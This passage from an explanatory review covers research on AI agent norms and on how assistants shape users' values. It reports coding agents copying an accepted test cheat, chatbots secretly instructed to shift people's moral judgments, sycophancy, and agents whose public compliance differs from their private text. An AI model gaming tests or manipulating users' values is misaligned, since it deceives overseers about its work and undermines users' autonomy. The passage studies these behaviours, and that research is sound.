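The effect of a bad example faded when the conversation ended. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. The models' weights never changed, so the habit depended on the text they were given. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how such deviations could last longer in agents that revise their own strategies, as imitation gradually turns one agent's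 deviation into the group's norm.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

### Contact without influence, and compliance in public

Agents can also interact on an enormous scale and hardly affect each other. Moltbook is a social network on which only AI agents post, comment and vote. By February 2026 it had more than two million registered agents, and some had reportedly created governments, currencies and a religion. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether taking part changed the agents. They converted each post into a numerical representation of its meaning and compared posts from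 different days.

After an early rush of activity, the average post stayed almost the same, while individual posts remained very different from each other. An average over tens of thousands of posts a day could stay steady even if no agent ever read another's posts, so this result is weak evidence. The results for individual agents are more informative. Agents didn't adapt to feedback on their posts or to the agents they talked to. None stayed influential for long, and the community didn't agree on which members were influential.

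Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory. The contrast with laboratory experiments supports their explanation. Ashery's agents could always see their recent encounters and earned points for matching each other, and Vaid's agents could open a record of how others had handled the same problem. A shared record lets a norm spread, but it can spread a way of cheating just as easily.

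A test that records only what agents do in public may overrate how well they follow a norm. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, put groups of ten agents through 16 rounds of conversation, in which a scripted facilitator moved from harmless topics to sexual pressure, shaming and threats of exclusion. The agents could speak publicly, whisper to each other or write a monologue that only the researcher saw. Some agents received no ethical instructions, while others received bare rules, rules with reasons, or a description of themselves as capable of moral reflection.

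In earlier simulations with Llama 3.3 in Japanese, Fukui found that rules given without reasons produced the widest gap between private text and public behaviour, and that adding reasons narrowed it. The new study covered more than 600 simulations and three further models, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Next and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of which reproduced the pattern. Because the Llama runs came from the earlier research, these failures are the main new evidence, and they count against any general claim that rules cause such a gap in models.

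The measure is also indirect. Fukui's "dissociation index" rises with the relative amount of monologue and of protective language, and falls with sexual content. An agent could therefore score highly by writing a long monologue that fully agreed with its public statements. The model also writes the monologue on request, so the text may not reveal what drives its public behaviour. A better test of hidden non-compliance would compare what agents do when they believe a sanction is possible with what they do when they don't.

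### From simulated people to real ones

Many researchers want to use simulations to predict how people would respond to a policy or a new norm. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that current methods cannot yet do this reliably. An agent playing a voter may sound convincing and still decide in a way no voter would, because its developers tested only whether it stays in character. Small changes to the character description, memory format or speaking order can alter the result, and a researcher may mistake this for an effect of the policy.

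Their second objection is that societies consist of more than conversations. Platforms decide which posts people see, and institutions decide what is allowed and what it costs. Suppose a social network plans to show false stories to fewer users. A simulation in which agents only exchange messages has no ranking system to change, so the researcher can only tell the agents that the policy exists. Li and Tao want simulations to model such mechanisms explicitly, along with who acts when and who sees what. They also criticise the habit of offering a few lifelike transcripts as proof of realism.

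A simulation can also mislead, less obviously, by giving agents knowledge that real people would lack. Suppose a simulated seller will accept 80 dollars and a buyer will pay up to 100. If one model writes both parts and knows both limits, it can settle on 90 immediately, whereas two strangers might bluff and lose the sale. A norm of fair dealing would then look easier to keep in the simulation than it is in a market. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) review earlier simulations in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* and report that results depend substantially on what each agent knows, as well as on the model and the prompt.

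Liu and colleagues nevertheless defend a narrower use of simulation. Their method, RePair, runs the same simulated world with and without one extra sentence in every agent's instructions, and repeats the comparison with different models and wordings. In a model of residential segregation, for example, the sentence might say that a household dislikes being in the minority. Across four worlds, 12 of the 23 rules added this way had a clear effect in the predicted direction.

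The method can also expose a false explanation. In a simulation designed to study how cooperation spreads from one partner to the next, some rules changed contributions in the first round, before any agent had seen what its partner did, so imitation couldn't have caused the change. But when the same dislike of inequality was worded differently, some wordings raised cooperation and others lowered it, which is the fragility that worries Li and Tao. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulations can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people but cannot replace those tests.

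Another reply is to check simulated people against real ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science*, gave agents the ages, occupations, religions and other characteristics of people in a global survey, then compared the agents' answers with the survey's results. The answers partly matched, and agents that worked in a country's own language came closer than English-speaking agents in 13 of 21 countries. But the researchers ran this check without news or contact between countries, to test whether the agents started with realistic opinions. Agents that start with realistic opinions may still not influence each other as people do.

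The experiments with letters give a reason for caution on that point. A forecaster who used agents as stand-ins for people would conclude that overturning a convention takes 2% of a population or two thirds of it, depending on the model and the letter. Experiments with people found that it takes a quarter.

### When the agents are the real subjects

These objections have much less force when researchers want to know how AI agents themselves behave. Ashery and colleagues say they don't use models as proxies for human participants, and Vaid's coding agents weren't standing in for people either, so the finding that 94% of them copied an accepted cheat is direct evidence about those agents. It remains uncertain whether agents at work will use the same models, have similar shared records and be as likely to encounter a first cheat, which Vaid planted in most of the experiments. Developers can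 investigate this with the systems they plan to deploy, and repeat the test whenever they change the model.

A simulation can show whether agents keep a norm, how many violators it takes to break it and whether a warning comes in time. It can't show that the norm is worth keeping, because its designers decide whose welfare counts. In a simulation of the claims office described earlier, every assistant might follow the norm of asking for needless documents, and the office might prosper. The harm to the woman with the flooded kitchen would lower the score only if the designers had included her welfare in it.

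## Mathematical models of people and assistants changing each other

The designers of a simulation can fix its measure of welfare in advance, but real people change their minds about what is good for them, and talking to an assistant every day may contribute to this. If an assistant adapts to what its user wants while its suggestions change what the user wants, it has no fixed target to align with. The instruction "give people what they want" then doesn't determine what the assistant should do, because different advice would lead the same person to want different things.

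Assistance games avoid this difficulty by assuming that the human's reward parameter *θ* never changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where *θ* changes.

### Which version of a person should judge

Carroll and colleagues adapt the Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that acts step by step to earn reward. Their version is a tuple

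$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

*S* and *A* are the sets of world states and actions, as in a CIRL game. *Θ* now contains the "cognitive states" the person could be in, including moods and beliefs as well as preferences. *R_θ* is the score the person would give an action while in state *θ*. The transition function *T* gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the cognitive state in which the person judges the next action.

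In one example, Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. A nudge leaves her energised, and without one she is tired again. When tired, Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Over three decisions, the totals are:

| Who judges | Never nudge | Always nudge | Better policy |
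|---|---|---|---|
| Diana as she was at the start | +30 | −300 | Leave her alone |
| Diana as she is at each moment | +30 | +100 | Nudge |
| Diana as she is at the end | +30 | +300 | Nudge |

The recommendation also depends on the length of the plan. It reverses over two decisions, where moment-by-moment scoring gives 20 for leaving her alone and 0 for nudging.

Bob's case has the same scores and transitions as Diana's, but here a recommender system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. At first he hates the idea, but once converted he wants more. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. No rule that uses only the scores and transitions can recommend one without the other.

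This choice is implicit in existing training methods. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time roughly amounts to moment-by-moment scoring. They compare standard RLHF to judging at the end, because raters score an answer after it may have flattered or misled them.

Scoring by a person's initial preferences can produce "reward lock-in". If the system first learns Bob's preferences after his conversion, it will keep him converted, and retraining may not help because he will ask for the same thing again. Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem. A one-step recommender would always choose clickbait, because the loss of the user's trust comes later.

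The paper compares eight criteria and finds that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as the system doing nothing. The tired version of Diana objects to every nudge, so under ParetoUD the system can't nudge her off the couch.

These toy examples prove that each criterion can fail but don't show how often it would. Adding up the points also requires assuming that 100 points from energised Diana are worth the same as 100 from tired Diana, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is contested.

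### An assistant that pulls its user towards the past

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, July 2026) extends the question from one person to a population. It simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, and represents each person's values as a list of 60 numbers. For example, one number might stand for how formally a person thinks colleagues should address each other, in a society that is steadily becoming less formal.

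For each person, the model tracks three quantities:

- *V* is the user's current values.
- *M* is the assistant's estimate of those values.
- *E* is the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best in present conditions.

Leaving out the influence of friends and small random changes, the update rules are

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t)$$

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w\,(E_t - V_t)$$

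At each step the assistant closes a fraction *λ* of the gap between its estimate and the user's values. It pulls the user towards that estimate with strength *α*, while the user learns from the environment at rate *w*. The assistant builds its estimate from the user's earlier values, so it always pulls the user towards values they held before.

Suppose the environment moves at a constant speed *v*. Eventually the user and the assistant move at the same speed, each some distance behind. For the assistant to move at speed *v*, *λ*(*V* − *M*) must equal *v*, so the assistant trails the user by *v*/*λ*. For the user to move at speed *v*,

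$$w\,(E - V) - \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lambda} = v$$

and solving for the user's lag behind the environment gives

$$E - V = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v$$

With *w* at 0.05, the value Tomašev and colleagues use by default, the lags are as follows:

| Assistant's pull *α* | Assistant's learning rate *λ* | User behind environment | Assistant behind user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20*v* | 10*v* |
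| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40*v* | 10*v* |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120*v* | 10*v* |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24*v* | 2*v* |

A moderate pull doubles the lag, and an assistant that learns faster removes most of the increase. But a doubled lag isn't necessarily serious. The model scores how well values serve a person as *e*^(−2*d*²), where *d* is the distance between those values and the environment. If the environment moved steadily at 0.002 per step, the default step size, the lag would rise from 0.04 to 0.08 and the person's score would fall only from 0.997 to 0.987. The loss becomes substantial when society changes quickly or the pull is strong.

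### Sudden shocks and the trust trap

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated abrupt changes, such as a new technology that makes old habits of cooperation useless. The population took longer to regain 90% of its earlier score when the assistants' pull was stronger, and it took longest when assistants with a strong pull also learned slowly.

Under the update rules, with *λ* at 0.1 and *w* at 0.05, a user with no pull from an assistant takes about 14 steps to close half the gap after a shock. A pull of 0.1 raises this to about 25 steps, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to about 80.

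In one simulation, an extreme shock came at step 30 of 150. The population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while the one with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from the new environment, which the paper describes as being trapped. However, the paper also proves that the effect of any single shock eventually fades, so value lock-in after one shock is a very slow recovery in this model. With the settings above, over a third of the gap would have remained for the strongly influenced users when the simulation ended, but it would still have been shrinking.

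People might be expected to drop an assistant that holds them back. In the model, though, the probability that a person uses the assistant depends only on how closely the assistant matches them:

$$P(\text{use}) = e^{-\gamma\,(V - M)^2}$$

where *γ* is the user's sensitivity to a mismatch. Raising the pull from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the user's lag behind the environment, but leaves the gap between user and assistant at 10*v*. The assistant seems to understand its user as well as ever, so use stays high while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

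Sycophancy makes the mismatch harder to notice. The model represents this by multiplying *γ* by 1 − *s*, where *s* ranges from 0 to almost 1. With *γ* at 5 and a gap of 0.5, a user who sees the mismatch clearly (*s* = 0) uses the assistant 29% of the time, compared with 78% when *s* is 0.8.

The equations model only half of this trap. The pull *α* doesn't depend on how often the person uses the assistant, so the assistant would still influence someone who stopped using it just as strongly. Heavier use means that an out-of-date assistant carries out more tasks, but it doesn't hold the person's values back more. The model could show that misplaced trust causes lock-in only if *α* depended on use.

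### Assumptions that produce the lag

In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, *α* measures how strongly an assistant influences its user's values. They call it "alignment strength", acknowledging in a footnote that the term is non-standard. Their main result is a proof that under steady drift, any increase in *α* makes people worse off. This result is about influence, although the name makes it sound like a case against aligning assistants closely with users. In the model, an assistant carries out the tasks it is given equally faithfully whatever the value of *α*, so it could follow instructions perfectly without influencing its user's values.

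The direction of the influence matters just as much. If the assistant pulled its user towards the present environment instead of the user's past, the lag would be *v*/(*α* + *w*), and a pull of 0.1 would cut it from 20*v* to about 7*v*. The finding that influence is harmful therefore follows from the assumption that an assistant can only pull its user towards the past, whereas real assistants also provide news, objections and other people's opinions.

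The model also treats the environment as right by definition. In the claims office described earlier, a new employee who came to accept asking for needless documents would fit in better and score higher, and an assistant that kept reminding the employee of their old standards would count as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that a pull towards older values might sometimes protect people.

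This assumption also affects the proposed remedy, "adaptive alignment", in which the assistant weakens its pull when the user's values are far from those that suit the environment and restores it once the user has caught up. In simulations this speeds recovery, but only if the assistant also updates its estimate faster. Otherwise the old estimate pulls the user back later. But applying the rule requires knowing which values suit the new conditions, and the paper acknowledges that a real system would need some indirect signal of this.

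Two extensions address influence on whole societies. In one, the environment follows what people currently value, as institutions often do. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from the environment, society changes at half the speed that outside forces would produce. Adding assistants with *α* equal to *λ* reduces this from half to a third. In the other extension, a developer's fixed principles pull every assistant towards a single point. For example, suppose two communities have best values of +1 and −1, and the developer's principles are at 0. If the pull from those principles is as strong as the assistant's learning rate, and *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if their members never meet.

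### Whether AI changes people's views

The models need evidence on whether assistants influence people's values, and in which direction. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the first question in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an unqualified relative. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided morality.

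The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating in the leniency condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 at follow-up. Among the 26 with scenarios in the strictness condition, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at follow-up. Ratings in the control condition did not change significantly.

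The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but pushing some ratings away from the middle would have been a clearer test. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. Participants found both chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the persuasion, though it isn't a direct measure of awareness.

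Tomašev and colleagues cite other experiments in which AI changed opinions. Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.

So influence is real, but researchers usually chose its direction in these experiments, and it often led people away from their earlier views. That supports an *α* above zero, but not the assumption that assistants pull people back. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot had no instructions to persuade, and the evidence from it is mixed. It favoured users' existing leanings but brought opposite sides closer together.

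Mutual influence between people and AI assistants could create a feedback loop across a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of users who are all estimating the same quantity. An AI system combines their beliefs and reports the result, which each user treats as independent evidence even though it includes their own opinion. The AI then learns from their strengthened beliefs, and everyone counts the same evidence again.

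The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: the number of users, the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting a belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, setting both weights to 0.09 gives a product of 0.81 and everyone approaches the truth, while setting both to 0.11 gives 1.21 and the group becomes confident of something false. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust others less as the group gets larger, so the threshold of 1 may be harder to cross than these small weights suggest.

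They looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over time, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

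Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, and they don't know why the drops occurred. The data also record what people typed, not what they believed. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion and starts using it for work emails may have the same faith as before.

### Static, dynamic and constructive alignment

One response to changing values is to let the system change with them. A statically aligned system keeps pursuing what people wanted when developers trained it, while a dynamically aligned system pursues what they want now. If people come to care about harm to animals, only the dynamic system takes this into account. In the equations above, a static assistant has a learning rate of zero. With a pull of 0.1, its user's values would move only a third as fast as the environment, so the gap between them would grow without limit.

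The term "dynamic alignment" can also refer to aligning AI systems whose own aims develop over their lifetime. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* (2022) proposes designing a "meta-function" to guide these changing aims towards behaviour that fits human values.

Updating a system as people change doesn't solve the problem of influence. A system that serves current wants may have an incentive to encourage wants that are easy to satisfy, and one that serves old wants may have an incentive to preserve them. Updating also requires continual monitoring, which reduces users' privacy, and it doesn't settle which version of Diana to obey. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues discuss, would weigh a person's past, present and future values together. In Diana's case, always nudging is better than never nudging once her energised self gets more than about 35% of the weight, but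 somebody still has to choose the weights.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so an assistant can't avoid shaping them. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Instead they want the system to improve people's wellbeing within limits on how it may change them:

- **Inner coherence.** It shouldn't set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values against each other.
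- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should still approve of what happened when they look back at the end.
- **Bounded influence.** Their preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors that affect their preferences shouldn't increase.
- **Empowerment.** The less certain the system is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

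These limits can distinguish Diana from Bob because they use information that the scores leave out. Both might approve in the end, but converting Bob gives him many false beliefs, while Diana's exercise does not. But the third limit needs more work. Its formula adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so a single lasting change of one unit would use up a budget of ten in ten steps, even if it benefited the person. Its second part is meant to limit speed, but it caps the distance at each moment, so it would still allow a sudden jump up to the cap.

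Kanwal and Tran describe their formulas as a sketch and leave the measures, budgets and baseline open. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

The hardest cases involve no factual error. An AI companion might gradually lead someone to care less about their friends and more about talking to it, until they sincerely approved of the change. The change would then satisfy reflective endorsement and would not violate epistemic integrity. If the person felt no inner conflict, the main protection left would be the bound on influence, whose strength would depend on a baseline and a budget that someone must choose beforehand.
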